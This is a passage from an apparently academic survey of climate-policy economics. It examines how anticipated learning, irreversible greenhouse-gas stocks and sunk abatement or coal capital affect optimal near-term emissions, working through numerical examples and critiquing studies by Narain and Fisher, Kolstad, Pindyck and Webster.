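Narain, Hanemann and Fisher later argued that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than the literature suggested. They pointed out that several conditions other economists had treated as necessary were only sufficient, so a model that doesn't meet them may still show the effect. They accepted that the effect fails in two cases, but thought these were rather special and probably not important in practice.

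Their logical point is sound, but the quadratic example shows that emissions do not always fit the broader claim. With θ at 0 or 1, learning raises emissions, even though lower emissions would leave the planner more freedom later. This result requires only that she would still want to emit something after the worst news. Karp and Zhang's climate calibration comfortably met that requirement, since their regulator would want negative emissions only if her estimate of damages became extreme.

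Narain and Fisher's 1998 simulations seem to contradict this. In them, irreversible stocks of greenhouse gases led to more investment in abatement, whereas Kolstad's numerical model had shown no such increase. Narain and Fisher thought earlier results depended partly on how economists had defined irreversibility. In their model, the stock is irreversible only if abatement cannot reduce it and it does not decay naturally. They cited an estimate that 13 to 18 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for several thousand years.

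But Narain and Fisher compared a reversible stock with an irreversible one, not learning with no learning. With θ at 0.5 or 2.5, the planner who learns emits 5.85 if emissions can be removed and 5.37 if they cannot. When removal is impossible, a planner who never learns emits almost the same amount. Irreversibility can therefore have a large effect on emissions even when learning has almost none. Their theoretical model produces an irreversibility effect even when the planner cannot act on new information, so learning cannot be its source.

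Whether the constraint is slack depends on costs and damages, and a planner with different estimates of them may be much closer to the limit. Many governments now aim for net zero emissions around the middle of the century. If that is the right plan on average beliefs, the right response to seriously bad news would be net removal, which resembles the case with θ at 1 or 3. How much this should affect emissions today depends on when the news arrives, because there is time to respond with faster cuts if emissions are still high, but not if they are almost zero.

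### Carbon removal

Large-scale carbon removal would loosen the constraint by allowing net emissions to fall below zero. Where the constraint binds, removal would weaken the reason to limit emissions now, because more of any excess could be corrected later. Expecting both learning and removal therefore tends to favour less abatement today than expecting learning alone. Removal would not change today's decision where the constraint already has no effect.

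The size of the change depends on the price of removal. Suppose θ is either 0.5 or 2.5 and removal costs 12 per unit, however many units the planner removes. After bad news, she removes carbon until the last unit left in the air does damage of 12. Knowing that she can do this, she emits 5.69 units in the first period, compared with 5.37 if removal is impossible and 5.38 if she never learns. At a price above 13.4, she would never remove carbon, so her first-period emissions would be the same as if removal were impossible.

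The planner may also be unsure whether the technology will work. If it has an even chance of being available at a price of 12, however severe the damage is, her best first-period emissions are 5.49. A planner who treats uncertain removal as certain would emit too much now. If the technology then failed and damage was severe, she would have more carbon in the air than if she had never counted on removal.

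Dangl and Wirl (2007) studied how the option to remove past emissions affects the best policy when future warming is uncertain. In their model, irreversibility affects emissions only if the future impact of today's emissions is uncertain. This is not true of every model. In the quadratic example, a planner who knew for certain that θ was 3 would emit 4.00 units now if removal were impossible. If removal were possible, she would emit 4.55 now and remove 0.91 later, because she gives later costs only half their value and so prefers to postpone some of the work.

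Removing carbon also does not necessarily undo the harm it caused. In the example, damage depends only on the stock that remains after removal, so removing carbon late is as good as never having emitted it. But Narain and Fisher's list of possible catastrophes includes the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which lower concentrations would not quickly rebuild. Removal can prevent that kind of harm only if it happens before the damage starts, and a planner who waits to learn how severe the harm would be may learn too late to prevent it.

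## Abatement equipment that cannot be resold

Much abatement needs equipment that is expensive to build and has no other use, such as the scrubbers that clean a coal-fired power station's exhaust. This spending is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover if the harm turns out to be small. A planner who expects to learn more may therefore abate less now to avoid wasting money. The irreversibility of emissions has the opposite effect and can lead her to abate more.

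### A plant that may prove useless

Suppose an abatement plant costs 100, and there is a one-half chance that warming is harmful. The plant prevents damage of 60 per period if warming is harmful and prevents nothing if it is harmless. There is one early period and three later ones, and the planner weights them equally.

A planner who will never learn expects the plant to save 30 per period. Building now is worth 4 × 30 − 100 = 20, and building after the early period is worth 3 × 30 − 100 = −10, so she builds now.

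A planner who will learn after the early period whether warming is harmful can wait, and build the plant only if it is. The plant would then save 180 over the three later periods, for a gain of 80 after its cost of 100. Since the chance that warming is harmful is one half, waiting has an expected value of 40, compared with 20 for building now. Waiting gives up expected savings of 30 in the early period but avoids an even chance of wasting 100.

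If she could resell the plant for the full 100 after good news, building now would be worth 70, and she would no longer wait. At a resale price of 40, building now and waiting are worth the same, and at any higher price she builds now.

Suppose again that she can't resell the plant, but that doing nothing in the early period causes a further, permanent loss L if warming is harmful. Waiting is then worth 40 − L/2 and building now is still worth 20, so the two irreversibilities balance at L = 40.

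| Situation | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 20 | −10 |
| Learning, no resale | 20 | 40 |
| Learning, resale for 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Learning, no resale, L = 40 | 20 | 20 |

The permanent loss lowers the value of waiting by L/2 for both planners, so it doesn't produce a learning effect of its own. If L is above 40, both build immediately and the learning effect is zero. If L is below 40, expecting to learn still eliminates early abatement. The planner who expects to learn never builds more than the one who doesn't, whatever the value of L. She would build more only if early abatement kept open a choice she might want later, as leaving the valley wild did in the dam example.

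### Kolstad's two papers

Kolstad examined the conflict between the two irreversibilities in a 1996 paper. He separated it from risk aversion, which makes a planner pay to avoid the worst outcomes even if the planner will never learn anything new.

Theory alone does not determine which irreversibility has the larger effect. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes an earlier version of Kolstad's 1996 theory, circulated in 1992. In that version, the pollutant never decays, and the government can cut emissions before or after it learns more about the benefits. Faster learning lowers first-period emissions if abatement involves no sunk cost, but may raise or lower them if at least part of the cost is sunk. The same general conclusion holds in the 1996 theory.

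Even without sunk costs, learning can raise first-period emissions, as it did in the quadratic example with damage severity of 0 or 1.

The other paper, Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), used a numerical model of the economy and the climate in which the damage from warming is uncertain and the uncertainty shrinks over time. Narain and Fisher report that the planner in this model invested less in abatement capital when that capital was irreversible, but did not invest more when the stock of greenhouse gases was irreversible.

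In that account, the two forces don't cancel, because one of them has no effect. Cancellation can't explain the small effects in the Ulphs' model or in Karp and Zhang's either, since neither includes abatement capital. Two irreversibilities could offset each other in some other model, but the best-known small effects arise without cancellation. Kolstad himself gives another explanation, the slow decay of greenhouse gases.

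The numerical paper also suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one, because it may encourage more flexible ways of cutting emissions. To see how this might work, suppose the country in the plant example can also run its existing power stations less. This costs 12 per period and prevents half as much damage as the plant, so it saves 30 if warming is harmful and 15 on average.

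A planner who never learns still does best by building the plant, which is worth 20, compared with 12 for running the power stations less in all four periods. A planner who expects to learn does better by running them less in the early period and then building the plant if the news is bad, which is worth 3 + 40 = 43. She still abates in the early period, but only half as much as she would with the plant.

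Suppose private firms make the choice, and the government taxes them for the average damage they do. The plant saves a firm 30 in tax per period, and running the stations less saves it 15. If the firm believes the tax is permanent, it builds the plant. If the tax will lapse after one period, the firm won't spend 100 on the plant to save 30, but it will spend 12 on running the stations less to save 15, which is what the planner wants. The government can then set a new tax based on the news.

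The advantage mostly disappears if firms expect the government to revise a "permanent" tax as soon as the science changes, because they will hold off building anyway.

### Pindyck's threshold for acting

In the plant example, all the information arrives at once. Pindyck instead modeled it as arriving continuously and asked how bad damage must look before a government should act.

In his basic model the government can end all emissions of a pollutant at any time, and the decision is final. Each tonne in the environment does damage of θ dollars a year. This changes at random from year to year, so the government always knows today's θ but never the future one. The pollutant decays at a rate δ, the discount rate is r, and θ has no upward or downward trend. If all of each tonne emitted enters the stock, emitting one tonne a year for ever does damage with a present value of

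θ / (r(r + δ))

If stopping that tonne costs k, ordinary cost-benefit analysis says to act once this value reaches k. A government that can wait for news should hold out for a higher θ. Pindyck showed that the ordinary threshold has to be multiplied by γ / (γ − 1), where γ is the positive solution of

½σ²γ(γ − 1) = r

and σ measures how much θ fluctuates in a year. Larger fluctuations bring γ closer to 1, which raises the threshold.

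In his numerical example, the discount rate is 4 percent, the pollutant decays at 2 percent a year, σ is 20 percent and the cost is $6,667 for each tonne of annual emissions. The ordinary threshold is $16. The multiplier is 2, so the government should act only when θ reaches $32. If σ is 40 percent instead, the threshold rises to nearly $60.

Pindyck set current damage at $20, between the first two thresholds. Ending emissions of 300,000 tonnes a year would cost $2 billion and prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the option of acting later is worth more, at $0.78 billion, so the government should wait.

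This comparison also shows the effect of learning, although Pindyck framed it as an effect of uncertainty. Damage is proportional to θ, so a government that would never observe θ again would plan on the average, which stays at $20, and would end emissions immediately. A government that expects to keep observing θ does nothing for now. Anticipated learning therefore eliminates all immediate abatement, a far larger effect than the few percent in Karp and Zhang's calibration.

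A more persistent pollutant reduces delay, but only in the way L did in the plant example. If the pollutant never decayed, the ordinary threshold would fall from $16 to $10.67, because each tonne would do harm for longer. Uncertainty would still double it, to $21.33. Pindyck concluded that uncertainty causes less delay when the decay rate is lower. That is true of the dollar gap between the thresholds, but not of their ratio. The multiplier is also the same if damage rises with the square of the stock.

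If the government can choose how much to cut, uncertainty makes it wait longer and then cut more. In another example, each further tonne costs more to cut than the one before. Without uncertainty, the government acts when θ passes $12, and at first makes only a very small cut. With σ at 4.5 percent, it waits until θ reaches $17, then cuts emissions from 300,000 tonnes a year to about 111,000. Even if the government can cut emissions a little at a time, uncertainty raises the threshold for every step, because Pindyck assumed that each step is permanent.

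The size of these effects depends on the assumption that all policy costs are sunk. Under that assumption, acting commits society to a permanent cost, while waiting adds only a little more pollution. Pindyck's sunk cost included future running costs, such as the extra price that power companies pay for low-sulphur coal. If the government could repeal the policy after good news, the companies could stop paying that extra price, much as the planner could resell her plant. Pindyck thought commitments to future costs were often inherent in environmental policy, citing the US Clean Air Act, but he accepted that treating all costs as sunk might be extreme.

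### Which irreversibility is stronger

In Kolstad's numerical model, sunk capital was the more important irreversibility. Narain and Fisher found the reverse in their 1998 working paper and attributed the difference partly to definitions. According to them, Kolstad counted capital as irreversible if it wears out slowly. They objected that a durable machine may still be cheap to convert to another use, and instead counted capital as irreversible if society can't turn it back into consumption.

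It matters both whether equipment can be resold and how long it lasts. A plant that cannot be resold is a small burden if it wears out in a year, but it may be a costly mistake if it lasts for forty. Durability alone shows little about regret, because long-lasting equipment reduces the need for new investment even when there is nothing to learn.

Kolstad and the Ulphs had restricted the stock of gases only by ruling out negative emissions. Narain and Fisher also required that the gases barely decay.

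In one theoretical model, society divides a fixed income between consumption, which causes emissions, and abatement equipment. At any moment a catastrophe may permanently reduce welfare to zero. In the steady state, consumption, equipment and the stock of gases no longer change. If society keeps any equipment in that state, it must keep buying more to replace what wears out. It therefore never wants to sell equipment, and being unable to do so makes no difference. By contrast, slower decay of the gases makes every tonne harmful for longer, so society consumes less and abates more.

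Learning plays no part in these results, because nothing society does after the catastrophe matters. Pindyck remarked that this kind of uncertainty has a very limited effect, because it only raises the effective discount rate. Narain and Fisher (1999) kept the assumption and the ranking in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, a theoretical revision of the working paper. They accepted that a model with learning might be more realistic, but said that including learning would make the mathematics intractable.

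The 1998 paper's simulations did include learning, with society surviving the catastrophe and then discovering whether the continuing damage is high or low. When the risk of catastrophe did not depend on the stock of gases, making capital less reversible mostly raised consumption, as in Kolstad's work, but by less than 1 percent. Making the gases less reversible lowered consumption, and lowered it more when capital was also made less reversible.

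Narain and Fisher then made the risk of catastrophe avoidable, or "endogenous", by letting it rise with the stock of greenhouse gases. Abatement equipment now had the additional use of reducing this risk, which fully offset the effect of the equipment's irreversibility. The effect of the gases' irreversibility became stronger.

The parameters help to explain this ranking. In the simulations with learning, society could recover half the value of its "irreversible" capital and all the value of its reversible capital. Partial resale can hide the effect of irreversibility. In the plant example, the planner builds at once if the resale price is either 50 or 100, and waits only if it is below 40. For the gases, the simulations compared decay of 30 percent per period with decay of 50 percent. The relative strength of the two effects therefore depends partly on how far Narain and Fisher moved each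 parameter.

In their journal article *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, Fisher and Narain (2003) used a two-period model in which the planner may learn about damages. As in their earlier work, sunk capital lowered first-period investment in abatement and long-lasting gases raised it, but this time sunk capital had the stronger effect. Its effect was also stronger than that of endogenous risk, which raised investment regardless of how sunk the capital was or how slowly the gases decayed.

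The change of model probably explains much of the reversal. In the 1999 theory no news could make equipment useless, whereas in the 2003 model the planner can learn that she did not need it. A two-period model also leaves less time for lingering gases to do harm, so their persistence matters less. The stronger effect of accumulated gases appears in the working papers, not in what Fisher and Narain finally published.

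In the later paper *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims describes the economic irreversibility as often, but not always, the larger of the two, and re-examines the 2003 ranking for a tipping point that society can avoid.

### Coal-fired power stations are sunk too

The models so far treat abatement equipment as the investment that people may regret. But while a government waits to learn, companies keep building coal-fired power stations, which are just as hard to resell if the news about climate is bad.

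The same reasoning as in the plant example applies in reverse to a coal station. Suppose the station costs 100, produces electricity worth 60 per period, and does damage of 60 per period if warming is harmful. Its net benefit is 60 per period if warming is harmless and zero if it is harmful. The odds are even, so the arithmetic is the same as before. Building now is worth 20 without learning, but waiting to learn is worth 40, so a planner who expects to learn postpones the coal station, which lowers early emissions.

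When equipment cannot be resold, the chance that news might make it useless is a reason to postpone buying it, whether it causes emissions or prevents them. The effect on near-term abatement depends on which kind people would otherwise buy. A country with growing demand for electricity may not be able to postpone both, and would then have to compare how much it could lose on each.

Irreversibility can favour earlier action on fossil-fuel equipment even when there is nothing to learn. Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, considered equipment whose returns people know will eventually fall, for example because climate policy will become stricter. They proved that society should stop investing in this equipment earlier if owners can't convert it to another use.

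For example, suppose a coal station costs 100 and earns 45 per period, but everyone knows that a carbon price will make it worthless after two periods. It will earn only 90, so nobody should build it. If the owner could recover the full 100 then, building it would be profitable. Because the owner can't, the station isn't built, and emissions are lower even before the carbon price arrives.

Baldwin and her colleagues found that once investment stops, existing stations for a time run at full capacity and earn more than other investments in the economy. Later their returns fall, and eventually owners leave some capacity idle. For the last stations worth building, the high early earnings have to make up for the later losses. Investors may therefore knowingly build a station that will become a "stranded asset", meaning one that loses its value before the end of its technical life. Irreversibility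 brings forward the end of investment by a minimum time that is greater for longer-lived equipment.

If the owners of coal and oil deposits expect a carbon tax to rise, they may extract and sell more fuel before it does, which increases emissions now. Economists call this the green paradox. The incentive for companies that burn the fuel works against this effect, because an expected tax makes a new power station less attractive today.

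Baldwin and colleagues added separate fossil-fuel and clean energy sectors to DICE, Nordhaus's integrated assessment model, and made investment in both irreversible. They ran the model with Nordhaus's damage function and also with a 2 °C limit on warming. Irreversibility made fossil-fuel investment end earlier only when the climate target was stringent enough. To keep warming below 2 °C, investment in coal-fired power stations had to end very soon.

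The coal-station example suggests how a planner who expects to learn which target is right would act, though Baldwin and her colleagues did not study that case. If bad news would justify a strict target, a coal station built today may become useless long before it wears out. The planner therefore has a reason to build fewer now, even if the current estimate of damages would justify only a mild policy.

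## Why today's choice hardly moves in Webster's model

Equipment that cannot be resold and carbon that cannot be removed both link today's decision to later ones. Webster proved in his thesis that expected learning can affect today's choice only if today's emissions change the marginal cost of later emissions. This marginal cost is the cost of emitting one more tonne, minus the abatement expense it saves. He used the result to explain a near-zero learning effect in a detailed MIT model, and published the study in *The Energy Journal* in 2002.

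### The proposition and its proof

Let x₁ and x₂ be emissions in the two periods, and let θ be the severity of damage. If today's emissions never change the marginal cost of tomorrow's, the second-period cost splits into two separate parts:

C₂ = A(x₁, θ) + B(x₂, θ)

A is the later cost of today's emissions, such as the damage from carbon still in the air. B depends only on tomorrow's emissions.

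A planner who learns θ chooses the x₂ that minimises B for that θ. A planner who never learns chooses the single x₂ that minimises the average of B, and usually ends up with a higher expected B. But neither planner's expected B depends on x₁, so both choose x₁ to minimise today's cost plus the average of A. They therefore choose the same x₁, however much harm today's carbon does later.

The proof also assumes that the planner's first choice doesn't limit which values of x₂ she can choose later. In the dam example, building today violates this assumption by removing the option of keeping the valley wild. Expecting to learn can then change her first choice even if the two periods' costs are otherwise separate.

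### When the two periods interact

A quadratic cost shows what happens when the periods do interact. Suppose the total cost over both periods is

a x₁ + k x₁² + b x₂ + c x₂² + d x₁x₂

The coefficients a and b are negative because the first tonnes emitted save more in abatement costs than they cause in damage. The squared terms make the marginal cost of emissions rise as emissions increase. With the interaction term d x₁x₂, each extra unit of x₁ raises the marginal cost of x₂ by d. Any of the coefficients may depend on θ.

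If the planner knows the coefficients in the second period, her best choice is

x₂ = −(b + d x₁) / (2c)

With that choice, the terms containing x₂ add up to −(b + d x₁)² / (4c). Writing E[ ] for an expected value, and a and k for their averages, her expected total cost is

a x₁ + k x₁² − E[(b + d x₁)² / (4c)]

This is lowest at

x₁ = (E[bd/c] − 2a) / (4k − E[d²/c])

provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. A planner who never learns uses the average values of b, c and d instead. Her solution has the same form, but she averages the coefficients before multiplying and dividing them, not afterwards. If d is always zero, both solutions reduce to −a/(2k), as the proposition requires.

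Learning matters here only if there is an interaction, but an interaction alone isn't enough. The equation for x₂ shows that the planner cuts second-period emissions by d/(2c) for each extra unit she emitted in the first. If d/(2c) is the same whatever she learns, the solutions for x₁ with and without learning are identical, however strong the interaction is. In the earlier example where she knew how fast marginal damage rose but not where it started, she would always cut half a unit later for each extra unit emitted today, so learning had no effect. In the example where she didn't know how fast it rose, she would cut either a third or five-sevenths of a unit, depending on what she learned, and learning lowered abatement by 10 percent.

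The worked example in Webster's 2000 report drops both the b x₂ and k x₁² terms. The formula then becomes

x₁ = 2a / E[d²/c]

This value of x₁ maximises expected total cost, although Webster calls it the cost-minimising choice. Without the squared term, expected total cost is a x₁ − x₁²E[d²/(4c)], which is a downward-opening parabola in x₁. With a = 4, c = 1 and d = 2, the formula gives x₁ = 2, where the cost is 4. The cost is 0 at x₁ = 0 and −60 at x₁ = 10.

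He omitted k x₁² because it doesn't produce a learning effect by itself, but without it the problem has no lowest point. The omission also affects his claim that learning always lowers x₁ in this example. Learning lowers the x₁ at the top of the parabola, but if k is large enough to give a true minimum, and a is negative with b still zero, it raises the best x₁. The proposition doesn't depend on the example, so it still stands.

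### The slope of the value of information

The same result holds without quadratic costs. As De Lara described, a planner who expects to learn also considers the value of the information, and that value depends on her first choice. He traces this approach to a 1984 paper by Jones and Ostroy on flexibility.

Suppose she starts from the uninformed planner's best choice. The uninformed planner's cost is lowest there, so a very small change in x₁ barely affects it. The change is worth making if it makes the information more valuable. She therefore emits more if the value of information rises with x₁ at that point, and less if it falls. For a small effect, the size of the change is roughly the slope of that value divided by the curvature of the uninformed planner's cost. De Lara's version requires the value of information to rise or fall over the whole range, which rules out a jump to some distant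 x₁ where information is worth much more.

The slope was zero in the earlier example with harm of $20 or $60 a tonne, because the information was worth $200 million however much the planner cut in the first period. The slope is also zero in every other case that Webster's proposition covers.

### The experiment at MIT

MIT's Integrated Global System Model links a model of the economy, with twelve trading regions and ten production sectors in each, to a simplified climate model. It ran too slowly for all the policy comparisons Webster needed, so he replaced it with simpler formulas that reproduced its results to within about 1 percent. He added Nordhaus's damage function and discounted future costs at 3 percent a year.

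The planner represents the industrialised countries that would have to limit emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Developing countries' emissions grow without restriction for the whole century. The planner tries to minimise the consumption lost to abatement and climate damage, and is unsure about three quantities:

| Quantity | Value with 80% probability | Value with 20% probability |
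|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 2.5 °C | 4.5 °C |
| Ocean mixing | 2.5 cm²/s | 0.5 cm²/s |
| Damage coefficient | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Slower ocean mixing leaves more carbon in the air and warms the surface faster. The two possible values of each quantity give eight combinations, and learning reveals which combination is true.

The first decision covers 2010 to 2019 and caps the yearly growth rate of emissions at one of eight levels, from 0 to 1.4 percent in steps of 0.2. The strictest level starts with the full Kyoto cut in 2010, and the most lenient imposes no control. The second decision covers 2020 to 2100 and ranges from a required fall of 0.8 percent a year to uncontrolled growth of 1.2 percent a year.

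Learning affected the second decision. Compared with a planner who learned nothing, one who learned would allow higher emissions with probability 0.80, lower emissions with probability 0.14, and the same emissions with probability 0.06. In the first decision, both planners chose no emissions controls.

Webster then varied the probability of the high damage coefficient from 0 to 1 while leaving the other two probabilities at 20 percent. Both planners still chose no control at every value. Their first decisions differed only when he changed all three distributions at once. In one case, he raised the probabilities of high climate sensitivity and slow ocean mixing to 85 percent each. Learning then made the first policy stricter, but only when the probability of high damage was between 95 and 97.5 percent.

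Webster's reference case gives a 0.8 percent chance that all three severe values are true together. That chance is about 70 percent in the case where learning mattered, which is far from the expert judgments behind his distributions. Learning still almost never changed the first decision when he lengthened the first period from ten to forty years, treated very slow ocean mixing as certain, or used discount rates from 0 to 10 percent.

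### What eight policy levels can hide

"No control" is the most lenient policy available, so the planner chooses it under many different estimates of the benefit of abatement. Suppose the weakest available control would cost $10 billion and bring expected benefits of $4 billion without learning. If the prospect of learning raised those benefits by half, to $6 billion, the planner would still choose no control, and the model would show no effect of learning.

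Coarse steps can also hide a learning effect when the optimum is not at the corner. The weakest control is 10 percent of the Kyoto cut, and each further step adds another 15 percent. A learning effect of a few percent of abatement, like the one in Karp and Zhang's climate calibration, would usually be too small to change which level is optimal.

The same steps can exaggerate a small effect if the planner is almost indifferent between two levels, because a slight change in expected benefits then moves her a whole step. That may have happened in the case with extreme beliefs. Learning widened the range of probabilities that justified a stricter policy by only 2.5 percentage points, but within that added range the policy changed by at least one level.

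*Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods* (Webster, 2008) used a later version of the MIT model with six policy levels. The planner again chose no first-period control, with or without learning. However, control became worthwhile once the probability of high damage reached about 0.2, only slightly above the 0.185 Webster had assumed. At some other probabilities, learning made the policy stricter or more lenient. The paper was mainly about political resistance to large policy changes, but Webster also remarked that the best policy stayed the same over some ranges mainly because the policy levels were discrete.

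### How small the effect is on a smooth curve

The 2000 report also contains a way to estimate the effect without the steps. Webster fitted quadratic curves to the model's second-period costs, one for high damage and one for low damage:

high: 27,108 − 2,482x₁ + 153x₁² − 2,648x₂ + 226x₂² + 177x₁x₂

low: 18,712 − 2,601x₁ + 145x₁² − 2,962x₂ + 196x₂² + 161x₁x₂

He gave each case a probability of one half and put the values of c and d into his stripped-down formula, leaving out the shared factor 2a. The scaling terms were 0.00738 with learning and 0.00739 without. Because they were nearly equal, he concluded that learning should hardly affect the first decision.

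Those terms describe the point where cost is highest, so their closeness doesn't show how much learning changes the best choice. If first-period emissions have no other cost or benefit, solving the full curves with all their terms gives a best x₁ of 6.144 with learning and 6.157 without, a difference of about 0.2 percent. Adding a linear first-period cost would move both values but barely change the gap. The gap is about 0.014 units, which is less than a tenth of a policy step whether the curves measure policy in steps or in percentage points of growth. Webster's conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, at least for these fitted curves.

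The value of information also shows that learning hardly changes the best x₁. Near that x₁, learning saves the planner about 131 in the units of the cost curves, and one more unit of x₁ lowers that saving by only about 3.

Webster's coefficients suggest that the effect is tiny because the planner would respond to first-period emissions in nearly the same way whether damage is high or low. For each extra unit emitted in the first period, the planner would make a substantial cut in second-period emissions, 0.39 units if damage is high and 0.41 if it is low. Webster gave a slightly different reason, very weak interactions between the periods, but the cross-terms, 177 and 161, are not much smaller than the coefficients on x₂², which are 226 and 196.

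Suppose the cross-term were 253 with high damage and 85 with low damage, and nothing else changed. Its average would still be 169, but learning would raise the best x₁ by about 10 percent. So learning has little effect in the MIT model mostly because the model leaves out uncertainty about the interaction. Webster writes in his thesis that the interaction must be both present and uncertain for learning to bias the first decision, and the 2000 report ends with a call for models that include that uncertainty.

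The model's interactions between periods come from both the economy and the climate. If the planner allows high emissions in the first period, companies buy equipment that burns fossil fuel. They can't switch some of it to another use when policy tightens, which makes later cuts more expensive. Using more fossil fuel now also leaves less for later, though Webster thought this effect was very weak. In the climate part of the model, early emissions warm the surface of the sea. Warmer water absorbs less carbon dioxide, so more of what people emit later stays in the air.

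The damage function adds little interaction between periods. Damage rises steeply with temperature, but over the range of near-term policies it is almost linear in the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so one more tonne today hardly changes the harm from a tonne emitted later. Kolstad's explanation is that a few years' emissions add little to a long-lived stock. This partly overlaps with the point about damage, because a small addition to the stock can't change marginal damage much. Webster rejected the explanation that learning had no effect because the damage was not "irreversible enough", since learning can matter whenever the periods interact in the right way, even if the limit on removing carbon never binds.

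### Two regrets

When the interaction is strong and uncertain enough, the prospect of learning can either raise or lower abatement in the first period. Webster explained this as a balance of two regrets. If damage proves mild, the planner will emit more in the second period and wish she had spent less on abatement in the first. If it proves severe, she will cut emissions more and wish she had started earlier. Knowing this in advance, she leans towards avoiding whichever regret is larger when weighted by its probability.

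We can measure these regrets in the earlier two-period example, where severity is either 0.5 or 2.5 and there is no carbon removal. At the emissions she would choose without learning, good news lowers the later cost of the last unit she emitted, and bad news raises it. The strength of each regret is the change in cost multiplied by the probability of the news that causes it.

| Chance of severe damage | Regret at emitting too little | Regret at emitting too much | First-period emissions without learning | First-period emissions with learning |
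|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 | 0.96 | 6.59 | 6.67 |
| 50% | 2.05 | 2.12 | 5.38 | 5.37 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 4.65 | 4.59 |

With even odds, the two regrets almost cancel, so learning barely changed her choice in the earlier example. At 10 percent, she emits more because the regret at emitting too little is larger. At 90 percent, the regret at emitting too much is larger, so she emits less.

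This is the opposite of the rule Webster proposed for skewed beliefs. He argued that if the planner expects low damage but sees a small chance of high damage, regret after bad news will dominate and learning will lower her emissions. If she expects high damage but sees a small chance of low damage, which he called the "sunk cost" case, learning will raise her emissions.

The small probability of rare bad news offsets the large regret it brings. When severe damage has a 10 percent chance, the average severity is 0.7. Bad news is 1.8 above that average with a probability of 0.1, and good news is 0.2 below it with a probability of 0.9. Multiplying each deviation by its probability gives 0.18 in both cases, and the two products would be equal at any other odds because deviations from an average always balance. If regret grew in proportion to the surprise, the two regrets, weighted by probability,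 would always cancel too. Skewed beliefs can make one weighted regret larger than the other only through the shape of the cost curve, and in this example the curve works in the opposite direction from Webster's rule.

Webster later summarised his earlier work as a case of "opposing irreversibility effects", one in the economy's capital and one in the climate. These effects explain why learning, when it matters, can either raise or lower optimal near-term abatement. They don't explain why learning had almost no effect in the MIT experiment, where a single interaction that hardly varied with damage was enough to produce that result.

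### Cheaper technology as an added interaction

To test a stronger interaction, Webster added induced innovation, meaning that climate policy speeds up the development of cheaper low-carbon technology. The original model assumed that technology improves at the same rate whatever the policy. In the new version, a stricter first policy lowered the chance that abatement would be expensive in the second period. The strength of this link could range from 0, which reproduced the original model, to 1, where the first policy completely determined the chance of high costs.

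With a link strength of 0.9 and Webster's usual distributions for climate sensitivity and ocean mixing, expecting to learn changed the first decision over large ranges of beliefs about damage. Both planners made the same choice when high damage was unlikely. The planner who expected to learn chose a stricter first policy when the probability of high damage was moderate, and a more lenient one when it was high. Webster reported a noticeable difference even with a weaker link.

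Extending the $20 or $60 example shows how this can happen. Suppose the cost of cutting one more tonne in the second period rises by $1 with every million tonnes cut, and an early programme would reduce that rise to 80 cents. The planner can cut at most 60 million tonnes in that period. The table shows how much the programme would save her.

| Chance that harm is $60 | Saving without learning | Saving with learning |
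|---|---|---|
| 20% | $98 million | $112 million |
| 90% | $352 million | $329 million |

If severe harm is unlikely, a planner who never learns will make only modest cuts, so cheaper abatement isn't worth much to her. It is worth more to a planner who learns, because she can use it heavily if the harm turns out to be severe. At a price of $105 million, only the planner who learns would buy the programme.

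If severe harm is very likely, the planner who never learns will make the largest possible cuts with the cheap technology, whether the harm is actually high or low. A planner who learns would cut much less if the harm turned out to be low, but she couldn't exceed those largest possible cuts if it turned out to be high. The programme is worth less to her as a result, and at $340 million only the planner who never learns would buy it.

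Early abatement raises the value of information by $14 million in one case and lowers it by $23 million in the other. Webster also limited how strict second-period policy could be, which may have contributed to his result, although he attributed the change of direction to skewed beliefs.

Webster called his version of induced innovation crude and meant it only as an illustration. Economists disagreed about how strongly policy stimulates innovation, and a strength of 0.9 is close to the maximum he allowed. The test shows that learning can matter when abatement today changes later costs enough, but it isn't evidence that this happens in reality.

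The MIT model and most comparable ones also left out Webster's other candidate interactions, such as thresholds beyond which ecosystems suffer much more damage and a collapse of the North Atlantic currents that help to warm Europe. Modellers omitted them largely because scientists understood them poorly and their size was very uncertain. But learning influences today's choice through uncertainty about such interactions, so omitting them made a small learning effect more likely. Webster reported in his thesis that when he added interactions of this kind, expecting to learn often favoured lower emissions now.

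Webster therefore thought it premature to conclude that the prospect of learning is irrelevant to near-term policy, and called existing models inadequate for answering the question. Adding a threshold or a better account of innovation would fix only part of the problem. *Sequential climate change policy* points out that in these studies the early decision affects the later one only through marginal costs and benefits. Real governments can also change their successors' options, for example by issuing long-lived emission permits whose owners will resist any later attempt to weaken the limit.

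## Assumptions under which learning matters more

The planner in Webster's model minimises the expected loss of consumption, so a dollar lost counts the same in a rich future as in a poor one. Information is free and arrives regardless of emissions, and there is no threshold beyond which damage jumps. Dropping any of these assumptions can make anticipated learning matter much more, but whether it raises or lowers optimal near-term abatement varies.

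### Risk aversion and prudence

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines when economics supports the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious, irreversible damage. The paper compares two societies with the same beliefs, only one of which expects new scientific information. By its definition, economics supports the principle if the society that expects information takes at least as much preventive action today as the other.

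People in their model benefit from consuming a product such as fossil fuel in two periods, and the product may do harm in the second. Their welfare in the second period is

v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

Here c₁ and c₂ are consumption in the two periods, δ is the share of c₁ that remains harmful, and x is the unknown harm per unit. The utility function v flattens as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. The periods interact because heavy consumption today leaves people poorer later, and losses hurt more when people are poorer. Damage alone doesn't make one period's choice affect the other, since each unit does the same harm however many others there are.

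The result depends on two measures of the shape of v:

absolute risk aversion: A = −v″ / v′

absolute prudence: P = −v‴ / v″

The primes stand for first, second and third derivatives. Risk aversion measures how strongly people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they want to save when their future income becomes riskier.

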